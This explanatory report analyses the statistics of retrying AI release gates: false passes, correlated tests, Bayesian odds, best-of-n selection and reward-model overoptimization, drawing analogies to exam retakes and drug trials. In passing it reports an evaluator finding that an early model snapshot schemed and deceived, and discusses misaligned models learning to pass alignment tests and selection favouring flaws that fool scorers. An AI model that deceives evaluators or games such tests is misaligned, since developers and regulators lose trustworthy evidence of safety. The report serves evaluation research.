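# Retrying until a pass/fail evaluation gate is passed

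## Release gates, attempts and false passes

A release gate is a test with a fixed pass mark that an AI model, or an update to one, must pass before its developer releases or activates it. The gate works as intended when the developer tests one model and accepts the result. But developers often have many models they could test, because a training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way). Every test result depends partly on luck, so the more checkpoints a developer tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by chance. If the developer reports only the one that passed, the pass is weaker evidence than it looks.

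A gate might require a model to answer at least 180 of 200 freshly drawn items correctly, or 90%. A model whose true rate is 86%, the share it would get right over an endless supply of such items, falls short of that standard. It answers 172 correctly on average, but the count varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 5, and it reaches 180 about 6% of the time. If a developer independently tries ten models that each have a true rate of 86%, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. With twenty such models, the chance is about 71%.

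Real release gates are more complicated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by the company's staff, and another before public release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" risk threshold in the company's safety rules. Reviews like these involve judgment as well as scores, so a figure like 6% can't be calculated for them. The arithmetic still applies to any part of the decision that depends on comparing a noisy measurement with a fixed pass mark.

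### The basic terms

A *variant* is one distinct candidate, such as a checkpoint, a fine-tune or a prompt configuration. Making a new one takes very little work. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, describes an experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and got substantially different results. An *attempt* is one submission of one variant to a gate. It counts even if the variant fails or the developer withdraws it halfway.

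A *false pass* is a pass by a candidate that does not meet the standard, such as the 86% variant when it scores 180 or more by chance. A *false fail* is the opposite error. A variant with a true rate of 92% meets the standard but still scores below 180 about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 90% does so about 44% of the time. The legitimate reason to allow retries is that forbidding them would reject a fair number of good models.

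The *candidate pool* is the population from which the developer draws variants, and its most important property is the share that is acceptable. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical study of release gates, gives the example of a training sweep of 500 checkpoints, about 2% of which meet the requirement. In such a pool, almost every attempt could produce a false pass.

The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false pass in a series of attempts. In the example, one attempt has an error rate of 6%, and ten attempts have a familywise error rate of 46%.

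The false pass rate for one attempt can be well above 6%. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a simple gate that promotes a candidate unless its observed pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below that of the incumbent, the version now in use. With 20 to 200 test items, this gate promoted between 29.3% and 41.8% of the candidates that were actually worse. If each attempt has a 30% chance of a false pass, ten independent attempts produce at least one false pass 97% of the time.

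### The chance of at least one false pass

Write *a* for the chance that an unacceptable variant passes on one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − a. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − a)^n, and so

P(at least one false pass) = 1 − (1 − a)^n.

With a false-pass rate of a = 0.06 per attempt and n = 10 independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.94^10, or about 54%, so the chance of at least one false pass is about 46%. This chance, called the familywise error rate, first exceeds 50% at the twelfth attempt.

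A developer who stops at the first pass makes attempt k + 1 only if the first k attempts all failed, which has probability (1 − a)^k. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of attempts, 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)^2 + … = 1/a, or about 17 for the 86% variants. *Retake Opportunities, Pass Probabilities, and Preparation for Exams* (Bertola, 2024) derives both results for students who may retake an exam. It also shows that with a maximum of N attempts, the expected number is (1 − (1 − a)^N)/a. A developer allowed ten attempts at one of the 86% variants would therefore use 7.7 on average.

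Bertola points out that ordinary retakes do not cancel out luck, because only those who fail take the test again, so a lucky early pass is never offset by later bad luck. Retries would even out the luck if every variant had to take the test ten times and the developer reported the average.

Simulations show the same growth. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated libraries of up to 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful to release, and gave each a separate test with a nominal 5% error rate. With 100 candidates, a rule that allowed the release of any candidate that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. The formula gives 99.4% for a = 5%. The lower observed rate implies an error rate of about 3.6% per test, which is consistent with candidates slightly over the release limit rather than exactly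 at it. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on auditing systems that release data, reports a search over 20 candidates. When each candidate had its own uncorrected test, at least one invalid candidate passed in 44.0% of 5,000 trials.

Attempts don't have to be independent for retrying to make a false pass likely. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) study AI systems that generate an answer, score it and revise it until the score is good enough. They prove that if every attempt has at least a chance c of a false pass, whatever happened on earlier attempts, then the chance of a false pass within n attempts is at least 1 − exp(−nc), and a false pass is certain if the attempts go on forever. For c = 6% and ten attempts, the bound is 45%, compared with 46% if the attempts are independent and each has exactly a 6% chance of a false pass.

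### When attempts share their luck

Attempts scored on the same test items may not be independent. Suppose all ten variants face the same 200 items. Wang (2025) compared models question by question in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that similar models tend to miss the same questions. If the 200 items happen to be unusually easy or hard, all ten variants' scores therefore rise or fall together.

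In an invented example, half of all item sets are easy, and a bad variant passes on them 11% of the time. On the hard half it passes 1% of the time, so a single attempt passes 6% of the time on average. Ten attempts produce at least one false pass 69% of the time on an easy set and about 10% of the time on a hard one. The average is 39%, below the 46% that fresh items for each attempt would give. The average is lower whatever numbers one picks, because 1 − (1 − a)^n is concave in a. The curve flattens as a rises, so the easy sets add less than the hard sets take away. The average wait for a false pass is also longer, about 55 attempts instead of 17, because a developer stuck with a hard set needs around a hundred. If all ten variants give identical answers, the familywise error rate is 6%, the same as for a single attempt.

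Pollanen notes that the expected number of false passes is the number of unacceptable candidates times each one's chance of passing the gate, whether or not their results are correlated. Ten unacceptable candidates, each with a 6% chance of passing, produce 0.6 false passes on average if the developer tests all ten. Using the same evaluation items across attempts correlates the results, so more series contain no false passes and a few contain several.

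### Four practices that look alike

People use "retrying" for at least four different things.

| Practice | What changes between attempts |
|---|---|
| Rerunning one variant | The randomness in the model's own answers |
| Trying new variants on the same items | The variant |
| Trying new variants on fresh items | The variant and the items |
| Taking one variant to several gates | The gate |

Rerunning a variant on the same items resamples only what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question. It does not change what Wang calls data noise, the luck of which questions the tester drew. Rerunning the 86% variant would achieve nothing if it gave the same answers every time, but in practice models' answers vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on a benchmark of software tasks and found that single-run scores varied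 by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once over repeated runs, but solved only 12 of those every time. A variant that scores a point or two below the gate can therefore pass on a rerun with no change to the model.

Drug regulators encountered this problem long ago. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes firms that repeated a laboratory test until it passed and then disregarded the failures. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and rejects it as unscientific.

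Adding gates lowers a variant's chance of clearance if it must pass all of them, and raises it if the developer may choose whichever gate it passed. With two independent gates of the kind in the example, the 86% variant has a 0.36% chance of passing both and about a 12% chance of passing at least one. Zhang and colleagues prove that a requirement to pass every test calls for no statistical correction for the number of tests, whereas a search over candidates does call for correction. Extra required tests add less when they miss the same flaws. In one of Pollanen's cases, with a hundred bad candidates for every good one, a developer who wants 99% of cleared models to be acceptable needs 8 independent tests, or 74 if the tests are moderately correlated.

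From here on, this report considers new variants, whether they are tested on the same items or fresh ones. Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. A self-modifying agent also tests a new variant each time it tries another change to itself. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats this repeated testing by agents as uncorrected multiple testing.

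### Better models and luckier draws

A failed attempt often leads to legitimate fixes, which nobody should discourage. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before developers decide on a release.

Two developers each have an 86% variant that has just failed the gate. One finds out what went wrong, retrains, and returns with a 92% variant, which passes 88% of the time. The other changes the random seed and resubmits, still at 86%, and passes after about 17 tries. Both can then truthfully say that their model passed a 90% gate on 200 fresh items. The passing score is little help in telling the two models apart, because a lucky 86% variant will usually score at or just above 180, and the 92% variant also scores between 180 and 182 roughly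 one time in five.

The failed attempts would show whether the model improved before it passed. Scores of 158, 167, 175 and then 184 suggest that it did, while a long run of scores scattered around 172 and ending in a 181 suggests that it didn't. An outsider who sees only the pass doesn't have this evidence.

In most real development, a developer fixes something, perhaps only slightly, and the repaired variant also gets another chance to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat any repair after a failed gate as a new statistical attempt, which needs new data or a testing plan fixed in advance. Cho and Sun set out to control one error, a release on a task that the system cannot reliably solve however often it tries. They do not hold early failures against a system that can eventually solve its task.

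### What decides how bad the problem is

Three facts about a gate matter most: how many attempts it allows, what the submitter learns from a failure, and who sees the failures.

For the 86% variants, the familywise error rate rises from 27% with five attempts to 95% with fifty. A limit on attempts helps only if people keep to it after disappointing results. The FDA therefore expects drug makers to write down the maximum number of retests beforehand and not to change it because of what they find.

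The formula also assumes that *a* is constant, which depends on what the submitter learns after a failure. If the submitter is told only "pass" or "fail", the next variant is close to a random draw and *a* stays near 6%. If the submitter sees scores or the items the variant got wrong, and the next attempt uses the same items, the submitter can tailor the next variant to those items. The chance of passing then rises with each attempt even if the variant's true rate stays at 86%, so the formula understates the risk of a false pass.

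The FDA wants all results, both passing and suspect, to be reported and considered in the decision to release a batch. This is not standard practice in AI evaluation. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of published benchmark results, warns that readers may be unable to tell whether a number came from a single run or the best of a thousand. One exception is Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4, which disclosed that the outside evaluator Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot because it schemed and deceived so often. *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the report and credits Anthropic for admitting this, but objects that the company did not bring Apollo back to test the final version. Readers therefore had no second result from Apollo to compare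 with the first.

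## What a pass proves after many attempts

The familywise error rates above apply to pools in which every variant is unacceptable. Most real pools contain some acceptable variants, and a developer whose model passes wants to know how likely it is to be one of them. Whether a pass after nineteen failures is weaker evidence of this than a pass on the first try depends on how much the developer knew about the pool beforehand.

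### A pool of known quality

In a hypothetical example that alignment researchers have debated, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developer intended. Of the models trained using these ideas, 10% are aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. Whenever a model fails, the developer discards it and trains another using an idea picked at random from the list.

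Of every 1,000 variants, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned variants, 90 also pass. A passing variant therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Because each variant is a separate draw, the chance that the first one to pass is aligned stays at 50% however many failed before it. Each attempt has a 9% chance of producing an aligned pass, a 9% chance of producing a misaligned pass and an 82% chance of failing. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt k from an aligned variant is 0.82^(k−1) × 0.09, and the chance that it comes on attempt k from a misaligned variant is the same. The factor for the earlier failures, 0.82^(k−1), appears in both and cancels out.

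The calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the test, the odds that a variant is aligned are 1 to 9. An aligned variant is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass multiplies the odds by nine and makes them even. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio.

This assumes that test results don't influence how the developer produces each variant. If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, and a small change would let a misaligned model pass, training will probably produce that change. Nearly every variant will then pass, whether or not it is aligned, so a pass leaves the probability at about 10%, where it started.

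### More releases, and more bad ones

Retrying does increase how often developers release a model. If 100 developers each have a pool like this one and make a single attempt, 18 of them release a model on average, and nine of those models are misaligned. If each may make up to ten attempts, 86 release a model on average, and 43 of those models are misaligned.

In both cases, half the released models are bad. That share matters to a customer deciding whether to trust one particular model. A regulator may care more about the chance that a given developer releases a bad model at all, which retrying raises from 9% to 43%. People who disagree about whether retries weaken a gate may be thinking of different quantities.

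In this example, a regulator's cap on the number of attempts would be a poor remedy. Suppose an aligned release brings a benefit B, a misaligned one does harm H, and not releasing does neither. Each release is then worth (B − H)/2 on average, whether it took one attempt or ten. If H is larger than B, the developer shouldn't release even after a first-attempt pass, because the gate is too weak. If B is larger, further attempts are worth making as long as they don't take too many resources. The argument for a cap has to come from something the example leaves out, most importantly doubt about the pool.

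### A pool of unknown quality

Nobody knows in advance that 10% of variants will be aligned. Critics of the example point out that the training ideas on any such list come from the same community, often the same people, and share that community's assumptions. Alignment may be easy enough that many of the ideas work, or hard enough that none do.

Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 10% of the pool is acceptable, as before, or that none of it is. An attempt fails 82% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of the first case by 0.82/0.90, or about 0.91. One failure is weak evidence, but nineteen in a row multiply the odds by 0.17.

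| First pass comes on attempt | Chance it is acceptable, pool known to be 10% acceptable | Chance it is acceptable, pool uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 50% | 22% |
| 20 | 50% | 12% |
| 50 | 50% | 1% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a variant is acceptable by nine on any attempt, but those odds are lower after many failures. The first variant has a 5% chance of being acceptable before its test, and a pass raises that to 32%. After nineteen failures, the next variant has only a 1.5% chance, and a pass raises that to 12%. The test would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 instead of nine for a pass on the twentieth attempt to justify as much confidence as one on the first.

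An outsider who doesn't know the number of attempts can only use an average. If the developer would have kept going until something passed, either pool would eventually have produced a pass, so the pass isn't evidence of which pool the developer had. The outsider's figure is then 25%, while the developer's own may be anywhere from 32% to almost zero. This is one reason to disclose failed attempts.

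Failures don't always count against the eventual pass. Suppose a developer has ten variants, knows that exactly one is acceptable, and tests each once in random order. Each failure makes the next variant more likely to be the good one. If the gate is wrong 10% of the time for good and bad variants alike, and the first nine fail, the tenth has a 50% chance of being the good one before its test and a 90% chance after passing. A long run of failures can therefore suggest either that the pool is bad or that the developer has used up its bad variants. Developers who train new checkpoints from the same recipe are closer to the first case, since they have no guarantee that the pool contains a good one.

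### Weaker tests and better pools

Another objection is that the example overstates how much a pass proves. If only 1% of variants are aligned, and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1% to about 2%. Defenders of the example concede this. They claim only that a developer who detects misalignment can discard the model and try another variant, and so doesn't have to choose between halting development and training against the detector. They also accept that testing only helps if some ideas on the list work and others don't, but they expect some to fail even if alignment is easy.

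According to a published response to the example, a good test is not always better held back from training. The odds that a variant is aligned after a pass are the starting odds multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio, and training can change both. Suppose training towards the tested property raises the share of aligned variants from 10% to 40% but makes the test easier to fool, lowering its likelihood ratio from nine to two. A passing variant is then aligned with probability 57%, up from 50% without the training. If the share rises only to 20%, the probability falls to 33%. On this view, there is no general rule, and both effects need to be estimated.

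The response also discusses cost. At an 18% pass rate, a developer needs five to six complete training runs on average to get one pass, and few organisations would throw away several runs that cost billions of dollars each. The response recommends using cheaper runs to learn which training methods produce failures, then dropping those methods. Suppose one method in ten always gives aligned models and the rest never do. If a developer trains two models with the same method and both pass, each pass multiplies the odds that the method is the good one by nine, provided the two results are independent. Together, the two passes raise the probability from 10% to 90%.

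Several weak tests can also provide as much evidence as one strong test. If 1% of the pool is aligned, passing seven independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of two, raises the probability of alignment to 56%, and passing ten raises it to 91%. But real tests are seldom independent.

### Tests that miss the same flaws

Pollanen calculates how much dependence between tests weakens the evidence from passing them. The main configuration is the case mentioned earlier, with 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one. Each test passes 30% of the unacceptable candidates and fails 5% of the acceptable ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is acceptable by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If the tests err independently, eight passes multiply the odds by about 10,000, raising them from 1:100 to 100:1, which meets a target of 99% reliability.

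Similar tests tend to miss similar flaws, and the model represents this with a hidden number θ for each candidate. For an unacceptable candidate, θ measures how well its flaw hides from the whole set of tests. Its score on test j is

S_j = √ρ · θ + √(1 − ρ) · ε_j

where ε_j is fresh luck on each test, and θ and ε_j both follow the standard normal distribution. The candidate passes if S_j is above a cut-off, which Pollanen sets so that 30% of unacceptable candidates pass any single test. Acceptable candidates follow the same formula with a lower cut-off, which 95% of them clear. The number ρ is the correlation between one candidate's scores on two tests. At ρ = 0 only fresh luck matters. When ρ is high, a flaw that has slipped past five tests will probably slip past the sixth, so the sixth pass adds little.

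The table shows how many tests a candidate must pass, without a single failure, before 99% of cleared candidates are acceptable.

| Correlation ρ | Tests needed | Share of good candidates that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

In this model, adding tests can always make a pass more reliable, but if candidates must pass every test, most good ones eventually fail one. With independent tests, requiring 15 passes out of 20 also meets the 99% target and keeps nearly every good candidate. But when the tests are correlated at ρ = 0.3, even a candidate that passes all 20 has only an 86% chance of being acceptable.

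Pollanen also applies the model to the earlier sweep of 500 checkpoints, ten of them acceptable. The team has 12 tests with the same error rates and assumes that ρ is 0.2. If it clears only checkpoints that pass every test, 93.7% of those cleared should be acceptable, with 0.4 false passes expected across the sweep. Forgiving one failed test would lower the acceptable share to 79.2% and raise the expected false passes to 2.3. But if ρ is actually 0.4, the strict rule gives a 61.6% acceptable share and 4.3 false passes. Misjudging ρ is therefore worse in this example than forgiving one failed test, and a team can't estimate ρ directly from a public leaderboard. Models on a leaderboard differ in overall quality, which makes their scores on different tests rise and fall together even if the tests have no blind spots in common.

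These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on any company's gate. A team could avoid the assumptions by running its gate on labelled candidates, but it would need many of them. In the main configuration, with a choice among 20 possible gates and at least 30% of good candidates surviving, certifying the 99% target would require about 221,000 unacceptable candidates with no false passes.

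Pollanen's percentages are also for a candidate drawn from the pool before testing. They still hold if a developer tests checkpoints in random order and releases the first to pass, provided that the checkpoints pass or fail independently. They do not hold if the developer finds several checkpoints that pass and then chooses among them by some other rule. If the developer chooses the fastest, for example, and flawed checkpoints tend to be faster, the chosen checkpoint will be flawed more often than the percentages suggest.

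### Exam candidates who come back

When someone retakes a professional exam, the earlier failure is direct evidence about that person, unlike when an AI developer submits a new variant to a release gate after a different one has failed. Suppose, as before, that 10% of candidates are qualified, and that 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified candidates pass. If a person fails once and then passes, the failure divides the odds that they are qualified by nine and the pass multiplies them by nine, which leaves the probability at 10%. A new variant that passes after a different one has failed has a 50% chance of being qualified, if the share of qualified variants in the pool is known. The 10% result for the retake assumes that the person learned nothing between the two attempts.

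Licensing bodies know about this problem. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, note that retakes raise the rate of false passes, and they cite earlier work showing this increase in sittings made up only of repeat candidates. Repeat candidates are less likely to be qualified, because most qualified people pass the first time. In the example, only about 1% of those who fail the first exam are qualified. *A Short Note on the Relationship Between Pass Rate and Multiple Attempts* derives formulas for how much the overall pass rate changes when candidates can retake an exam but their ability stays the same.

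When few candidates are unqualified, retakes mostly correct undeserved failures. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* estimates that fewer than 2% of the candidates for three medical exams were unqualified. About a third of the unqualified candidates passed any given exam, but more than twice as many people failed as were unqualified. Most of those who failed had therefore been unlucky, and 60% to 65% of them would have passed an equivalent second exam.

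Candidates also study between attempts. McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, tried to separate learning from luck using records of a British exam for physicians with no limit on attempts. The records covered 70,856 attempts at the first part by 39,335 candidates. Luck can push one person over the pass mark, but it shouldn't keep raising the average mark from one attempt to the next. The average kept rising until the tenth attempt on the first part, the fourth on the second part and the sixth on the clinical exam. The gains shrank each time, and each candidate seemed to have a ceiling, which for some was below the pass mark. According to *The second time around* (2010), years of research on high-stakes written exams show that people who repeat them usually gain marks but still pass considerably less often than first-time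 candidates.

McManus and Ludka conclude that a fixed limit on attempts is irrational. Luck starts to help on the second attempt and helps a little more on each one after that, with no sudden change at the seventh, the first attempt that a limit of six would rule out. Most people who pass a retake do so on the second or third attempt, so that limit would not affect them. McManus and Ludka propose a pass mark that rises with each attempt, rather than a fixed limit or unlimited attempts at the same pass mark. On Bayesian grounds, they would also make the pass mark depend on the candidate's earlier scores, so that someone who failed badly has to do better than someone who just missed. This agrees with the uncertain-pool calculation, in which later passes need a higher likelihood ratio to justify the same confidence.

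*Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits, timing and frequency*, McLachlan's review for the body that oversaw medical training in England, recommends a limit of four attempts, then at least a year of targeted retraining, then no more than two further attempts. McLachlan finds that gains may level off after two or three tries, and judges that passes after more than four attempts without retraining are likely to be false. The disagreement is partly about facts, since McManus and Ludka saw improvement continue for much longer on one of their exams. But both positions depend on whether the candidate has changed since the last failure, and McLachlan's proposal has the advantage of making a change more likely before the next attempt.

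McLachlan also reports evidence that the number of attempts is informative even among people who eventually passed. In studies of doctors who took the British entry exam for those trained abroad, the number of resits predicted later referral to professional regulators and sanction by them. This group-level correlation is weak evidence about any one doctor, but it is what one would expect if the candidates who needed more attempts were weaker on average.

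Margolis and colleagues warn that setting a higher pass mark for repeat candidates may raise equal-protection concerns, because it holds people to different standards on the same exam. They list other rules that boards have considered, such as using a candidate's average score, most recent score or best score within a set period.

### Two successful trials out of many

To approve a drug, the FDA has generally asked for at least two convincing clinical trials. "Convincing" is commonly taken to mean statistically significant at the 5% level. Under that reading, a drug could meet the requirement no matter how many of its other trials failed.

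van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2017), in *A simulation study of the strength of evidence*, generated artificial trials until they had sets with exactly two significant results out of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 20. They then pooled all the data in each set and calculated a Bayes factor, which is the number of times more likely the data are if the drug works than if it doesn't. The evidence grew weaker as the number of trials behind the two successes rose. With a drug that had a small real effect and 20 patients in each group, two successes out of five gave a Bayes factor below 3 in 22% of simulations, which is barely worth mentioning by the usual conventions. With two out of twenty, the pooled data favoured no effect 10.4% of the time, even though the drug did work. For a drug with no effect at all, the pooled data usually pointed the right way when there were many trials, despite the two successes.

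The simulation includes only sets with exactly two successes, so it doesn't show how often regulators would see such sets. Its designers also stress that the FDA weighs safety, trial design and other matters rather than simply counting significant results.

In a follow-up, van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2019), in *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence*, give the chance that a useless drug gets at least two successes in five trials:

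1 − [(1 − α)^5 + 5α(1 − α)^4]

Here α is the chance that a single trial of a useless drug comes out significantly in its favour, usually 2.5%. If a company runs two trials of such a drug, the chance that both succeed is about 0.06%. With five trials, the chance of at least two successes is 0.6%, and extending the formula to twenty trials gives nearly 9%. Requiring a second success is a strong safeguard, but it weakens as the company runs more trials.

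Approved antidepressants often have mixed trial records. The FDA approved citalopram after two of five trials gave significant results, and mirtazapine after five of ten did. The follow-up compared counting successes with pooling the evidence from every trial. Pooling did slightly better, mainly when trials were small, and the difference vanished with 400 patients in each group. The case for pooling is therefore strongest when tests are small and noisy.

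Pooling can also show that a product works even when many of its trials failed. *Comparing the evidential strength for psychotropic drugs* describes 16 trials of paroxetine for depression in the FDA's records. The agency considered nine of them questionable or negative, but the pooled data were still about 10,000 times more likely if the drug worked than if it didn't. Small trials of a drug with a modest effect will often miss statistical significance, but a result that falls just short in the drug's favour still adds to the evidence that it works.

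## Picking the best of many variants

A developer who stops at the first pass uses only the pass/fail result for each variant. If the gate also returns scores, the developer can instead test n variants and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. When the quality of the pool is known, earlier failures don't change the chance that the first variant to pass is acceptable. In best-of-n selection, however, the number of variants tested matters, because the top scorer of 50 has had to outscore more variants than the top scorer of ten and has usually had more luck.

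Suppose a developer tests ten variants, each on a separate set of 200 items, and all have a true success rate of 86%. The highest score averages about 179. With 27 variants, it averages about 181, which clears the 90% gate of 180 even though the top-scoring variant is no better than the others.

### How far ahead the winner is

Suppose the n scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from its average. All n fall below x with probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, and averaging over it gives

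E[highest score] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. The integral has no simple general solution, but a computer can evaluate it for any n.

| Variants tested | Winner's expected lead over the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The first ten variants give a lead of 1.5 standard deviations, and the next ninety add only one more. The lead approaches √(2 ln n) when the number of variants, n, is very large, but this approximation is poor for the numbers a developer is likely to test. At n = 27 it gives 2.57, while the correct value is 2.00.

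### What the lead is made of

Suppose the true scores of 27 variants, meaning the scores they would get with unlimited test data, have a standard deviation of 5 points. The actual test is short, so each measured score also contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 6.3²), or about 8.0, and the highest measured score is about 16 points above the average.

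Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of such a lead is real. If true scores and errors are both normal and independent of each other, the expected true lead is the measured lead multiplied by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

Here that ratio is 25/64.7, or 0.39, so the winner's true score is about 6 points above average. The other 10 points are selection bias, the amount by which a winner's measured score overstates its true score because the developer chose it for that score.

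The multiplier does not depend on n. A developer who has all 27 scores can estimate their average and spread, then correct the winner's score by shrinking its lead over the average, but an outsider who sees only the winning score can't.

The 6 points are a real lead only on this test. Some of them may come from a fit to the test's peculiarities, such as graders who like long answers, and those points won't carry over to ordinary use. Suppose general quality contributes a standard deviation of 4 points to the true scores and fit to the test contributes an independent 3, for a combined spread of 5. The 6-point lead then divides between the two in proportion to their variances.

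| Data per variant | Apparent lead | Luck | Real improvement | Fit to this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Four times as much | 11.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

More data removes the luck and raises the real improvement from 4.0 to 6.4 points. But it doesn't separate quality from fit to the test. The ratio between them stays at 16 to 9, and the points gained from fit increase too, because a more precise test also makes it easier to pick variants that suit it.

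### How strongly each method selects

A common measure of selection strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which this section calls the shift. It is the average, over the selected variants, of the logarithm of how many times more common each variant is after selection than in the pool. The shift is zero when selection leaves the distribution of variants unchanged.

For a pass/fail gate, let q(x) be the chance of drawing variant x from the pool, let p be the share of the pool that passes, and suppose for now that a given variant always passes or always fails. The developer keeps drawing until something passes. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt k and is variant x equals (1 − p)^(k−1) · q(x). Adding this up over all k gives q(x)/p. Every passing variant is therefore 1/p times as common as before, and

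shift = ln(1/p)

The shift doesn't depend on the number of attempts. A gate that passes 6% of the pool produces a shift of 2.81, whether the developer needed one attempt or a hundred. If luck decides some of the passes, the shift among the variants is smaller, because the gate is partly selecting for lucky test results.

For best-of-n selection, describe each variant by the share u of the pool that it outscores. If no two variants tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's u is below a given value with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 in the pool. The shift is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over winners. Since ln u averages −1/n for the winner,

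shift = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.40 for ten variants, 2.33 for 27 and 2.93 for 50, and it has no upper limit.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, although several earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Taking the best of n outputs then means finding a good one, so the shift never exceeds ln 2, the value the gate formula gives for p = 1/2. Best-of-n selection can therefore exceed the gate's limit only if the scores distinguish among the variants that pass. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound, along with bounds for other measures of shift.

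With fine-grained scores, best-of-n selection overtakes a gate at roughly n = e/p, where p is the gate's pass rate, or about 45 variants when p is 6%. For example, suppose 1% of the pool has a flaw that the test doesn't detect and that happens to raise scores. In the worst case, every flawed variant passes the gate, and the share of flawed variants among those released rises from 1% to 1%/6%, or 17%. More retries can't raise it further. If flawed variants outscore all others, best-of-n selection releases one whenever the sample contains one, which happens 24% of the time with 27 variants and 63% with 100.

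The shift also limits how much even good selection can raise average quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a shift of K can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). For the best of 27 variants with a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit is 10.8 points, slightly above the 10.0 points that selection with unlimited data would achieve.

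Both shift formulas assume that the developer draws every variant independently from the same pool. This assumption fails if the developer studies a failed variant and changes the training recipe, because the next variant then comes from a different pool. The gate still makes passing variants at most 1/p times as common as they were in the new pool, but it doesn't limit how far the new pool has moved from the old one. If each of ten rounds of revision shifts the pool by ln 2 and the shifts add up, the total shift is 6.9, the same as from a single gate that passes one variant in 1,024.

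Gao and colleagues measured this difference in language models by how far each method shifted outputs from those of the original model. Under best-of-n selection, the shift grew with the logarithm of n, since every candidate came from the original model. Under reinforcement learning, where each step builds on the model from the previous one, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed a larger shift than best-of-n selection to do the same good or harm, so the size of the shift is a poor way to compare such different methods.

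### What happens to true quality as n grows

Most of the evidence comes from a related practice, in which a model generates n answers to one question and a scoring model picks the best. These experiments select among answers rather than model variants, so their figures don't carry over directly to release gates. But the selection works the same way, and researchers can use a much larger n than any developer could with whole models.

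Gao and colleagues used one large scoring model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then picked answers using the small models and checked them with the large one. True quality rose at first and later fell, following

true gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the shift and α and β are constants for each scoring model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

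Random scoring errors can't explain the fall, because under the variance formula above, the winner's true lead is a fixed fraction of its measured lead and so keeps growing with n. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the scoring model's training data. For example, a scorer may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

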